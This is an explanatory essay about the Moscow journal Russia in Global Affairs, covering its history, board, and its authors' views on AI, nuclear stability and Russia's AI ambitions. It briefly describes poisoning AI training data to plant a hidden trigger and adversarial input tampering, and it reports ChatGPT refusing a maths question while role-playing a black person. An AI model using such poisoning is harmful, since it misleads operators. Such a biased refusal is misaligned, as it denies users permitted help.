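# Russia in Global Affairs: a Moscow foreign-policy journal on AI and strategic stability

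## What is Russia in Global Affairs, and who runs it?

*Russia in Global Affairs* (Россия в глобальной политике) is a Moscow foreign-policy journal founded in 2002. The Russian edition comes out six times a year and the English edition four times. Fyodor Lukyanov has edited it from the start. Many of its contributors are Russian scholars, diplomats and officers, and a fair number are foreigners. They write about subjects including war, nuclear weapons, trade routes, Russia's neighbours and artificial intelligence. The English issue for January–March 2026, *Towards Zero*, had a print run of 500, so few people can be reading it on paper. The journal gets attention mostly because of the people around it, including Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov and Yuri Ushakov, an aide to President Putin, who both sit on the editorial board.

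### The launch

The journal grew out of the Council on Foreign and Defense Policy, a non-governmental association usually known by its Russian initials, SVOP. A group of scholars, soldiers, diplomats, journalists and politicians set up SVOP in early 1992, just after the Soviet Union dissolved. In *Без картины мира*, the May–June 2022 Russian issue of Россия в глобальной политике, Lukyanov wrote that its founders wanted to bring together people who cared about the country, whatever their convictions, and keep them exchanging ideas.

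Ten years later, SVOP started a journal modeled on *Foreign Affairs*, which belongs to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York membership body somewhat like SVOP. The two journals agreed to exchange articles. The Russian journal's May–June 2022 issue, published eleven weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, still carried translations from *Foreign Affairs*, including Andrew Krepinevich on nuclear arms and Rory Stewart on Afghanistan. The "About" page on the Russian journal's website no longer mentions *Foreign Affairs*.

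Sergei Karaganov, then the head of SVOP, presented the pilot issue at a news conference on 26 November 2002. *Russia* (2002), a report by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, is the fullest account from the time. Karaganov said the journal's main task was to educate Russia's present and future elite about what was really happening abroad. He argued that over the previous decade Russia's dependence on the outside world had grown faster than its understanding of it, and that the gap was becoming dangerous. Up to half of each issue would be Western articles translated into Russian. Lukyanov explained the title by saying that politics had become "global" because no country, whatever its policies, could any longer shield itself from events elsewhere.

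The English edition was meant instead to help inform foreigners about Russian intellectual debates. Vyacheslav Nikonov, deputy chairman of the board, complained that the rest of the world knew nothing of them. Mikhail Ozerov, the edition's editor at the time, told reporters that it would also float "trial balloons" on Chechnya, terrorism and disarmament to see how foreign leaders reacted. An essay in it may therefore express the author's own view, or somebody in Moscow may want to test that view on foreigners, and the text alone seldom shows which. But Ozerov made that remark before the edition existed, so it is weak evidence of what the editors have done in the twenty-odd years since.

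Two details on the "About" page of Russia in Global Affairs seem to be wrong. The editors write there that the English edition started in November 2002 and that the Russian one was bimonthly from the outset. Only the pilot issue came out in November 2002. Lukyanov (2008), in *Our First Five Years*, dated the first regular issue to January 2003, and the editors presented the English edition that same month. The sociologist Yanitsky (2003), who reviewed the new journal in *Перспективы глобализации*, called it a quarterly. The issue numbers are consistent with both accounts. The Russian issue for May–June 2022 is number 115, which matches four issues in 2003 and six a year from 2004 (six a year from January 2003 would give 117). The English issue for January–March 2026 is number 93, which matches four a year from January 2003.

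### Founders and backers

Russian periodicals register with the state under their founders' names, and SVOP has always been one of the journal's founders. The masthead of Russia in Global Affairs (2004) lists SVOP's partners as the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, the big-business lobby, and the daily newspaper *Izvestia*. Both dropped out in February 2013, when the journal re-registered. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, then announced that it had joined SVOP and the state news agency RIA Novosti as a co-founder.

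Reference works still list SVOP, RIAC and RIA Novosti as the journal's current founders, but by May 2022 the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, had replaced RIA Novosti on the masthead. The founders in 2026 are SVOP, HSE and RIAC. Lukyanov and Karaganov both hold posts at HSE.

Nobody expected the journal to make money, and the editors planned to send many copies free to universities and libraries. Businessmen have paid for at least part of it. The first backers included the metals magnate Vladimir Potanin and Semyon Vainshtok, who ran the state oil-pipeline monopoly. In 2004 the trustees also included men from Aeroflot, Lukoil's overseas arm and the conglomerate Sistema. In 2026 the only trustees are Potanin, who is chairman, and Ruslan Yunusov, co-founder of the Russian Quantum Center. In a fifteenth-anniversary editorial, the editors singled out Potanin for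 thanks and wrote that it would have been "a bumpy journey" without him.

### Lukyanov and Karaganov

Lukyanov came to the job from journalism. According to RIAC's profile, *Fyodor Lukyanov*, he studied philology at Moscow State University, worked on Moscow radio's broadcasts to northern Europe and for an American firm, the Sawyer Miller Group, and then wrote and edited for three Moscow dailies. He now leads SVOP, the association that founded the journal, as chair of its presidium, and is a research professor at HSE. Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center's *Fyodor Lukyanov* adds that he is research director of the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum where foreign experts meet Russian experts and Putin.

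Karaganov is the journal's senior figure. The anniversary editorial calls him "the founder and publisher of our journal, or rather its inspiring leader". He chairs the editorial board, is honorary chairman of SVOP's presidium and supervises the academic work of HSE's faculty of world economy and international affairs. He is best known abroad for a 2023 essay arguing that Russia may have to use nuclear weapons against targets in Europe.

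The editorial board formally makes the final decision on whether to publish an article. The foreign minister, who sits on the board, probably doesn't review manuscripts, and Lukyanov and his two deputies, Natalya Kostromskaya and Alexander Solovyov, presumably make the day-to-day choices.

### Who sits on the board

Officials have sat on the journal's board since the beginning. The first board included Igor Ivanov, then foreign minister, and the Kremlin spokesman Sergei Yastrzhembsky, and the pilot issue opened with a letter from Putin. Ivanov and Yastrzhembsky joined as private individuals, and the journal still lists Lavrov and Ushakov "in a personal capacity."

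Russia in Global Affairs' *Editorial Board* web page currently lists 22 people. It appears to be newer than the January–March 2026 masthead, because it lists the foreign-policy scholar Dmitry Trenin as president of RIAC, while the masthead still lists Ivanov. Besides Lavrov and Ushakov, the members include Konstantin Kosachev, deputy speaker of the upper house of parliament; Leonid Slutsky, who leads the nationalist LDPR party in the lower house; and Vladimir Grigoryev, who runs a department at the ministry for digital development and mass media. The heads of HSE, the diplomats' university MGIMO and the news agency Interfax are also members, as is Andrei Kokoshin of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

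The big change is in the foreign names. As late as May 2022 the board of Россия в глобальной политике had ten foreigners among its 33 members:

- from the United States, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, the economist Fred Bergsten and Gideon Rose, a former editor of *Foreign Affairs*
- from Germany, Karl Kaiser and Horst Teltschik
- from Britain, Lord William Wallace
- from Finland, the former president Martti Ahtisaari
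- from Bulgaria, the political scientist Ivan Krastev
- from France, Thierry de Montbrial, who directs the French Institute of International Relations
- from China, the retired general Xiong Guangkai

Only de Montbrial and Xiong remain. Arvind Gupta, a former deputy national security adviser of India, has joined them, making three foreigners out of 22. The invasion of Ukraine is the obvious explanation for most of the departures, but the lists don't include reasons, and not all eight left in protest, since Ahtisaari died in 2023. All ten names were still printed in the first issue the editors put together after the invasion had become a long war. It is unclear whether each of the ten had agreed to stay by then or the editors had not yet changed the page.

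Some Russians have also left the board since 2022, including the liberal politicians Vladimir Ryzhkov and Irina Khakamada, and Alexei Arbatov, one of the country's best-known arms control specialists. The board is now smaller, with a higher share of Russians and officials.

Foreigners are more common one level down, on Russia in Global Affairs' Board of Advisors, where 13 of the 20 members work outside Russia. They include Marlene Laruelle of George Washington University, Anatol Lieven, Andrei Tsygankov of San Francisco State University, Glenn Diesen in Norway and Da Wei of Tsinghua University in Beijing. These are academics and analysts, whereas the departed board members were mostly well known in Western policy circles.

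### The English edition and its kinds of article

The 2002 plan for the English edition was to mix original articles with pieces that Russian authors had already published at home and that foreigners would otherwise not see, rather than simply translate the Russian edition, and the mixture continues. According to ISTINA, a research database at Moscow State University, the English edition accepts manuscripts in English or Russian, translates the Russian ones in its own office and publishes only in English. It takes research, interviews, book reviews and replies to earlier articles.

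Over the years the editors have moved the journal towards academic publishing. In 2002 Karaganov talked about educating an elite, but the current statement of aims is about original research and the exchange of scientific knowledge. Scopus, a large commercial database of scholarly journals, has indexed the English edition since 2018. Two articles on technology show the academic format. They are Karasev's *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020, 29 pages) and Stefanovich's *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025, 12 pages). Each has an abstract, keywords, a DOI (a permanent identifier for citing and finding a text) and author-year citations. Both men work at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and Stefanovich acknowledges a state research grant.

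A DOI shows only that a text appeared in a numbered issue. Russia in Global Affairs (2026) lists 17 items in the first English issue of the year, and all of them have one, including Lukyanov's two-page editorial and a four-page piece on transport corridors. An abstract and references are better signs of how much research went into a text. Short commentary on the website normally has no DOI, abstract or references, so readers have to take its facts on trust or look them up.

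According to the "About" page of *Russia in Global Affairs*, experts who do not know the author's name review every submission within about six weeks. The author then sees their criticisms and "may take them into account or ignore them", whereas other journals usually expect authors to address objections or explain why they haven't. A reference list lets readers check an article's sources, which is an advantage over the commentary, but it doesn't guarantee that the author had to fix the problems reviewers found.

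### Strategic stability and technological sovereignty

Strategic stability is the older of two terms that recur in the journal's articles about technology. Karasev, following a joint statement that the United States and the Soviet Union issued in Washington on 1 June 1990, defines it as a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first.

Strategic stability fails, for example, when two countries keep their missiles, each with several warheads, in silos whose positions the other side knows. One missile can then destroy several of the enemy's. In a crisis, whoever fires first wipes out much of the opposing force, so both leaders have a reason to fire early rather than risk losing their own missiles, even if neither wants a war. If the missiles are instead on submarines that nobody can find, the victim of a first strike can still retaliate, so the attacker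 gains nothing and neither side has a reason to hurry. Missile defences complicate this, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike.

On 25 June 2016 Russia and China issued a joint statement on "global strategic stability". As Karasev explains it, the phrase now covers the overall state of international security, not only the military condition that follows from the state of nuclear arsenals. Under the 1990 definition, one can ask whether a new weapon makes a first strike more tempting, with some hope of an answer. The 2016 definition lets a government call almost anything it dislikes in another's foreign policy destabilising, and it is hard to say what would prove it wrong.

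Russia's position falls somewhere between the two. It has sought an arms-control regime for all strategic weapons, nuclear and non-nuclear, offensive and defensive, but Stefanovich notes that the emphasis is still on removing reasons for a first strike. The list of weapons is longer, but the question is the same as in 1990. He also points out that two countries can fully satisfy what he calls the "narrow" understanding and still fight below the nuclear threshold, where new technologies give them more and more ways to do so.

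Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to make its own decisions about key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers or platforms. A country that designs its own chips but must have them made abroad has some technological sovereignty, but a single export ban could take it away.

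## How do its authors think AI affects the risk of nuclear war?

The journal's two research articles on the subject both conclude that AI could make nuclear war more or less likely, depending on what armed forces use it for. Both authors worry most about software that finds the other side's hidden weapons, or that gives a leader bad information when only minutes remain to decide. Neither says much about a computer that launches missiles by itself. Karasev made most of the argument in 2020. Stefanovich returned to it in 2025 and added a complaint about American cynicism that is only partly justified.

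### Finding submarines and reading warnings

Karasev's article was published about two years before ChatGPT. It discusses "weak" AI, which performs one strictly defined task such as recognising images. He found almost no specific examples of military use and no serious evidence that the proposed systems would work as well as their backers hoped, so he calls his conclusions hypothetical.

Karasev thinks the effect of AI depends on how a state plans to use its nuclear weapons. A state that plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate needs enough of its weapons to survive. A state can also plan to launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. Karasev writes that Russia has adopted this posture. Weapon survival matters less under this posture, but the sensors have to be right, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

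If AI enabled autonomous sea drones to find missile submarines, both sides would have more reason to fire first. Karasev treats this as a theory rather than an existing capability. Researchers outside Russia share the worry. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the sea as a particular focus for military machine learning and warned that making submarines easier to detect could threaten the survival of nuclear forces.

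Similar software could make war less likely if a state used it on its own warning data. The people who watch early-warning satellites and radars have a few minutes to decide whether a signal is an attack. Better analysis would make a mistaken launch less likely, and faster processing would leave more time to think, though this helps only if leaders use the time to check the warning. Karasev likes both benefits, but he also quotes two Western researchers, Altmann and Sauer, who wrote that in such moments "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

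He discusses submarines and warning data separately, but the two effects interact. If Russia came to doubt that its submarines would survive, it would depend even more on launching on warning. Each false alarm would then be more dangerous, even if better software had made false alarms rarer.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the submarine argument easier to judge. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea with 100 warheads each, and no other nuclear weapons. An enemy attacks and sinks every submarine it can locate at that moment. Locating one submarine doesn't help the enemy locate another.

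| Chance of locating each submarine | Warheads that survive, on average | Chance that no warheads survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 450 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 250 | 3% |
| 90% | 50 | 59% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |

The average falls steadily, but the chance of losing everything stays near zero for a long time and then climbs fast. At 50%, the attacker can expect to destroy half the force, but 97% of the time at least one submarine escapes, and its 100 warheads could destroy the attacker's largest cities. Even at 90%, there is a 41% chance that at least one escapes.

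Now suppose the enemy has a single network of drones running the same software, and on any given day it has a 50% chance of locating all five submarines and a 50% chance of locating none. An average of 250 warheads still survive, but the chance that none survive rises from 3% to 50%. An attacker cares much more about that chance than about the average. Timing matters for the same reason, because an enemy that spots one submarine on Monday has probably lost track of it by the time it spots another on Thursday.

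Gradual improvement in sea drones wouldn't by itself make a first strike sensible, especially against Russia or the United States, which also have land-based missiles and bombers. But a government doesn't know how well an enemy can detect its submarines, and if it overestimates this, it may fire early out of fear.

### Bad data and unknown attackers

Karasev writes that automation removes some human errors but adds others, mostly in how a system receives and interprets data, and that a weak AI can't always recognise its own mistakes. Attackers can also cause failures. They can slip bad examples into the training data so that the system later reacts in a chosen way to a particular pattern. He calls this a "cognitive bomb". They can instead alter the inputs to a trained system. In image-recognition experiments, tiny changes to a picture have completely changed the result.

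An attacker may therefore be able to mislead the operator into a mistaken decision by changing the data he receives, without seizing the launch controls. A rule that a human must always decide gives little protection against this.

Older nuclear systems had some accidental protection because engineers had built them to order, kept them off public networks and used parts so old that few could contain hidden functions. Modernisation is removing these advantages, and isolation was never a complete defence. Karasev's examples are the malware that reached Iran's isolated nuclear facilities, probably on a removable drive, and the modified version of Windows XP on Britain's nuclear missile submarines. British officials said that submarines at sea are cut off from outside networks, but the researchers Abaimov and Ingram replied that someone could plant malware during maintenance. Karasev admits that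 secrecy makes it hard to judge how serious the threat is.

Cyberattacks are also hard to trace quickly. They can come from anywhere, and a country that launches on warning may not have time to wait for an investigation. In a crisis, a third party could stage an attack so that one nuclear power blames another. Karasev concludes that small countries, and even non-state groups, have indirectly become part of the nuclear balance.

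His evidence for this worry was mixed. He cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the malware used in Iran, cost $100 million to develop, and he accepts that a highly destructive attack takes a team of specialists and models of the target. In 2020, these requirements probably limited the suspects mostly to states. AI has since made hacking skills easier to acquire, so his worry looks better founded now than when he wrote.

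He also objects to "public attribution", in which a government names a culprit and others believe it without evidence. Western governments often name Russia, so a scholar at a Russian state institute has reason to dislike it. But he has a point about the danger, because the 2018 American cyber strategy listed military force among the possible responses to an attack.

### What the UN had achieved by 2020

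Karasev hoped for international rules but found few. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a non-binding norm that states should not use computers to damage one another's critical infrastructure. The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017, and a year later the talks split between two competing groups. Separate talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, had produced guiding principles but no treaty. Russia was among the states that refused to negotiate one.

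He thinks like-minded countries will probably have to agree on rules among themselves first. For Russia and the United States, he suggests a narrower step, which is to work together to protect nuclear command and control from third parties. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. This is probably his most practical idea, since both governments would suffer if an outsider faked an attack. But it would be awkward to do, because neither wants to show the other where its systems are weak.

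### Why no technology is simply stabilising

Stefanovich covers more weapons than Karasev and sorts new military technologies into three groups:

- support technologies, such as supercomputers, quantum technologies and satellites, which help with design, planning and surveillance
- combat technologies, such as hypersonic engines and other propulsion for new missiles
- universal technologies, such as machine learning for data analysis, AI in logistics, and new materials and propellants

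AI is in the universal group, so it is unlikely to have one fixed effect. An army can use it to schedule repairs, read satellite images or steer a missile.

Stefanovich also divides military AI into onboard systems and decision-support systems. Onboard AI runs inside the weapon, for example in a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions to a human, who makes the decision. The two can overlap, as in a drone swarm. Decision support probably matters more for the risk of nuclear war, because it includes software that interprets early-warning data. He expects AI to become more widely used for that work over the next decade and, on the whole, to give commanders a better understanding of the situation.

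He gives several reasons for refusing to call any technology stabilising or destabilising. Its effect depends largely on the scenario in which a state uses it. Rivals respond to almost every move, either by copying it or by countering it in another way. A government may also see almost any new system on the other side as a bid for unilateral advantage. By his account, American missile defences led Russia to develop new ways of delivering nuclear warheads, and Washington then cited those to justify developing its own arsenal. The same new weapon can also have opposite effects. Faster missiles may frighten the other side because they are harder to stop, but if each target then takes fewer missiles, both sides might agree to keep fewer.

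Stefanovich doesn't apply his point about perceptions evenly. He writes that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilising than not, while new technologies may be "extremely destabilizing" given America's determination to stay ahead. But Americans are unlikely to find Russian hypersonic missiles reassuring, and that should count if perceptions matter as much as he says.

His proposals are modest. Since universal rules are hard to agree on, each country could declare what it considers acceptable and what it would always treat as unacceptable. Experts could write shared glossaries so that people at unofficial talks mean the same thing by "artificial intelligence", though he admits that a glossary could itself become a problem. He also wants governments to reveal something about how an operator's orders reach a weapon and how staff use decision-support systems in early warning.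 Revealing this would help most with the dangers Karasev described, but it is probably also the proposal governments are least willing to accept.

### Is the American position cynical?

The United States has pressed for human control of AI in nuclear command. Stefanovich calls this an attempt to impose American views in an extremely sensitive area. He also finds it "rather cynical", because the US military openly wants AI in its own nuclear systems and hires private companies to supply it. He cites Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril that will exchange and process data from military satellites, including early-warning satellites.

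In the main agreement on the subject, reached in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) later quoted those words. Neither president promised to keep AI out of early warning, communications or planning. Lattice moves and processes data but doesn't decide whether to fire, so an American president can buy it without breaking the promise.

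"Impose" also seems too strong. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months before Xi agreed. The Edge Singapore reported that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand its weapons to AI, and that human control over the decision was "a good place to start". The agreement is also the kind of declaration that Stefanovich recommends. He even lists an American initiative on responsible military AI as a useful first step.

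He makes a better version of his objection in a footnote about people approving what AI-assisted systems suggest, citing Lavender, software that Israel used to designate targets in Gaza. A president may make the final decision knowing only what the software has selected. Karasev's operator may also be working from doctored data, so a promise that a human will make the final decision seems to offer little protection.

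Western researchers have much the same worry:

- SIPRI lists unreliable output, vulnerability to cyberattack and a lack of good data among the obstacles to using advanced AI in nuclear systems. (Fortunately, nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack to train on.)
- Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports experts' warnings that corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch.
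- Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, takes Russia as her case and argues that AI brings speed, opacity and bias into nuclear decisions, which upsets the assumption that fear of destruction keeps leaders cautious.
- Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), warns that speed may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the decisions themselves.

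Kimball also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. So Stefanovich is right that the US is interested in the technology, and that interest has grown since he wrote.

But AI in nuclear command is much older than this dispute. According to SIPRI, both the Soviet Union and the United States used rule-based AI for it during the Cold War. Programmers write the rules, so the system's behaviour is predictable. Early-warning systems use rule-based AI to spot a launch, calculate the missile's path and pass the result to people to check. Machine-learning systems find their own patterns in data, and their response to an unfamiliar signal is much harder to predict. Russia seems interested in them too, and is reportedly developing AI control for its S-500 air-defence system.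 Moscow may escape the charge of hypocrisy because it wasn't the one pressing for the promise, but its software could fail in the same ways.

The best evidence for Stefanovich's charge came after his article. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and urged nuclear states to publish policies to that effect. The UN recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States voted against the resolution, though it had agreed to a narrower promise a year earlier. Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a Singapore institute.

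Britain and France had already promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which goes further than the Lima wording because it covers the information as well as the decision. A vote against the resolution therefore doesn't show that a government wants machines to decide. Britain and France may have disliked other parts of the text or being told what to do. The vote does suggest that Washington, like the other nuclear powers, prefers promises it has worded itself.

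The Trump administration has kept talking to China about AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

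Countries without nuclear weapons want more. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control of all weapons and warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

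### A general's view from 2026

The English edition seems to have run only one other article on military AI in 2025 and 2026, *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (Baluyevsky and Pukhov, 2026). Yuri Baluyevsky was chief of Russia's General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and Ruslan Pukhov directs a Moscow defence think tank. The article is seven pages long, mostly about drones in Ukraine, and has no references, so it is informed opinion more than research.

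They expect AI to "remain secondary for a long time", less important than cheap components and communications networks. But they also think computing power will determine how strong countries are, and AI is one of the things it makes possible. In their view, sensors, satellites and fast data processing will gradually make everything visible, from a trench to a strategic target, and allow automated systems to find and strike targets worldwide.

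Baluyevsky and Pukhov add that much better missile defences could undermine deterrence. They are concerned with weapons that an enemy shoots down after launch, whereas Karasev was mainly concerned with those it destroys before launch. The two dangers reinforce each other. In the invented example, an attacker whose defences could stop 100 warheads would need to find only four of the five submarines.

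They don't say how good such defences would have to be, or when anyone might build them. Stefanovich is more sceptical, writing that missile defence has had limited success so far and that attackers generally have the advantage, though he doesn't rule out a breakthrough against hypersonic weapons.

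## What place do its authors see for Russia in the AI rivalry between the United States and China?

The journal's authors accept that the main contest is between the United States and China, and they look for a separate role for Russia. In 2021, four of them hoped that Russia would build its own technology ecosystem and lead a bloc of countries around it. By 2025, two others were arguing for leadership in AI ethics, a much cheaper goal. Russia has shown little sign of achieving either so far. Their more modest claim, that Russia can sustain enough AI research for its own defence, is easier to believe.

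### Join a platform or build one?

A technology ecosystem is a set of companies, platforms and standards that work together, so a country that adopts one part tends to end up needing the rest. Bezrukov, Mamonov and colleagues (2021), in *International Competition and Leadership in the Digital Environment*, saw two that mattered, an American one and a Chinese one. (Andrei Bezrukov is a former Russian intelligence officer who lived undercover in the United States until 2010.)

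The four authors described the American ecosystem as the oldest, largest and best developed. American companies let the whole world try their products at little cost, an openness that people like. The authors expected Americans to put up barriers once they began to doubt their own dominance. The Chinese ecosystem is smaller and closed to outsiders. The party leadership moves money into the technologies it thinks most promising, and China attracts other countries with low prices and by co-financing their projects. Its industry was growing so fast that its leaders did not need to hurry.

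The prediction about barriers has held up well. The United States has since banned exports of advanced chips to China and restricted flows of data that it once wanted to keep free. But the prediction was fairly easy to make in 2021, since Washington had started restricting the Chinese company Huawei in 2019.

Russia could negotiate terms for joining one of the two ecosystems or build its own. *Russia in the Digital World*, a second essay by the same authors from June 2021, gave Russia a minimal and a maximal task. The minimal task is to keep control of its own decisions in the main areas of national security, which is technological sovereignty applied to defence. The maximal task is to create a competitive ecosystem, lead a "techno-economic bloc" and help write the new rules.

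The two tasks differ greatly, mostly because of money. Suppose a competitive AI model costs $1 billion to train. A company with a billion users must earn $1 from each to cover that cost, while one with 100 million users must earn $10. About 200 million people speak Russian, so a Russian ecosystem hoping to compete on price needs customers in other countries. The maximal task therefore more or less requires the bloc.

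### The hope of common ground with Europe

The 2021 authors saw Europe as a possible partner because, they wrote, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands shared Russia's fear of depending on the United States and China. They thought Europeans might listen to Russian arguments for a data interoperability standard, a common format that lets different countries' systems exchange data. America and China had plenty of data and less reason to share it. The authors also warned that political differences could prove "an insurmountable obstacle", which they counted as another reason for Russia to build its own platform.

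A year later Russia invaded Ukraine. Microsoft, Amazon and Google limited their cloud business with Russian companies, and Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, lost the power supply to its data centre in Finland, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia's "Sovereign Internet" Campaign* (2026). Russia's communications regulator also began blocking some Western cloud services.

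The journal's leading figures have stopped seeking closer ties with Europe. Karaganov wrote in *To Eurasia with Intellectual Freedom* (2025) that the West's long dominance was ending, "thanks largely to Russia". Later that year, the journal published his "Europe: A Bitter Parting". Bezrukov's *A Great Redivision?* (2026) opens by discussing an impasse on the Ukrainian front.

Even without the war, Russia and Europe would probably have had little common ground. In *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty*, a German analysis published in the month of the invasion, Epifanova and Dietrich (2022) found that the main goals of Russia's leaders were technological independence and control of information. European governments also wanted technological independence, but few would have joined a project that included control of information.

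### Leading on ethics instead

Pomozova and Litvak (2025), who both teach at Moscow universities, describe a much weaker Russian position in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*. They note that before 2020 observers wrote of an AI race between America, China, the EU and Russia, but that only America and China are in it now. In the 2023 Global AI Index, Russia ranked 19th in infrastructure, around 29th in human resources and 39th in research, behind New Zealand, Greece and Qatar. It ranked 38th in another 2023 index, which measured governments' readiness for AI.

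They argue that Russia can still do well in discursive competition, the rivalry between states over whose concepts and norms others adopt. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI could escape human control or help criminals, so every state has a reason to cooperate. But the leading states fear that restrictions would help their rivals, so they won't accept many.
2. Governments publish almost identical principles, such as safety, transparency and human rights, but they hold different values. American and EU documents stress inclusivity and gender balance, while Russian and Chinese ones don't.
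3. Several ethical systems will therefore exist side by side. Countries with similar values can form "ethical coalitions", write joint codes of conduct and trust one another enough to work together.
4. Russia can unite such countries even though it is behind in the technology.
5. Russia is cautious about "ideologized" information, so its standards may work better than Western ones and appeal to others.

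The first three steps are reasonable, though the authors go too far when they write that no binding treaties exist and that nobody is negotiating one. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, which had expelled Russia two and a half years earlier, opened a binding AI convention for signature. So a kind of ethical coalition did form, as one would expect from the argument, but without Russia.

The fourth step is less convincing. The EU influences AI rules despite being weak in AI companies, but it has a rich market of about 450 million people that foreign companies want to enter. Russia's market is smaller and under sanctions. Pomozova and Litvak also admit that Russia's ethical regulation "remains unimpressive so far" and mostly reacts to what others do, and they suggest working with foreign experts to improve it. They quote the Russian AI strategy's line that spreading ethical norms "should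 not hinder the pace" of AI development, a position that may not attract other countries to an ethics coalition.

### Does avoiding "ideologized" data help?

The fifth step is the weakest. Pomozova and Litvak write that people who manipulate data for ideological reasons will get false results and lose to "objective approaches". They have a point, since a medical AI trained on doctored records will give bad advice, even if the records were doctored with good intentions. Their example of ideologized data is "positive discrimination", which they say could do harm in medicine, but they don't describe a case where it has.

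The medical case they do describe supports the opposite conclusion. They cite the researchers Raz and Minari on genetic risk scores, which use many small differences in a person's DNA to estimate their chance of getting a disease. If the data come mostly from white Europeans, the scores can mislead doctors about everyone else, so some patients get too much screening and others too little. The remedy is to collect data from more kinds of people. That is one meaning of "inclusivity" in Western documents, and here it makes the AI more accurate.

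The same is true of their chatbot example. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether some people are worse at mathematics, and it answered no. When they then told it to play a black person, it declined a question because the question required mathematical knowledge. The refusal was both biased and mistaken, so correcting it would bring the model closer to reality.

The authors also apply the word "ideology" to only one side. They report without objection that Putin wants traditional culture to regulate technological progress, with ideals of goodness and respect for people taken from Tolstoy, Dostoevsky, Chekhov and Soviet science fiction. One could argue in defence that a country may decide what AI is for according to its traditions and still keep its data accurate. But that would also allow Americans and Europeans to pursue gender balance, and Russia's supposed advantage would disappear.

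The fourth and fifth steps are also in tension. If Russian standards are simply more accurate, countries of every outlook should want them, and Russia doesn't need partners with "similar dominant values". Members of a coalition that depends on shared values would be choosing an ideology too.

Russian practice makes the claim even harder to defend. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026), a new law puts domestic models under state control, and Moscow hopes to export the approach. The Carnegie Endowment's *In the Kremlin's AI Propaganda Blitz, the Noise Is the Signal* (2026) describes fragmented and often illogical Russian propaganda campaigns that use AI and can pass for real public debate. A government that runs such campaigns will struggle to persuade others that it is unusually careful about ideology, although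 the campaigns don't directly refute the argument, because propaganda isn't training data.

### Would other countries follow Russia?

In 2026 Kazakhstan, which borders Russia and has close business ties with it, became the only country to join both the American-led AI initiative and its Chinese-led rival, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules.

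Kazakhstan still works with Russia on AI. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Moscow's main AI conference in November and told Putin that Yandex and the state-owned bank Sber were welcome in the Kazakh market. But a month earlier he had met the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia in Astana, where a Kazakh company announced a large order for Nvidia's B300 chips, which Russia can't legally buy.

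So a country can work with Russian companies without treating Russia as a leader on AI. Kazakhstan might still sign a Russian code of ethics, since signing would require little of it and needn't exclude the other two groups. For the same reasons, its signature would be weak evidence of Russian leadership.

### Russia's models, chips and people in 2026

Russia has its own widely used large language models. Ifeng's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese overview of Russian AI, lists YandexGPT Pro 5.1 and Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as the main ones. Yandex's browser, which includes its Alice assistant, has 71 million monthly users and ranks among the ten most-used AI products on phones worldwide. In internal tests, YandexGPT matched expensive commercial models on more than 60% of the Russian-language tasks tested. That is a respectable result, but tests chosen by a model's developer usually overstate its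 ability, and sanctions have removed much of the foreign competition.

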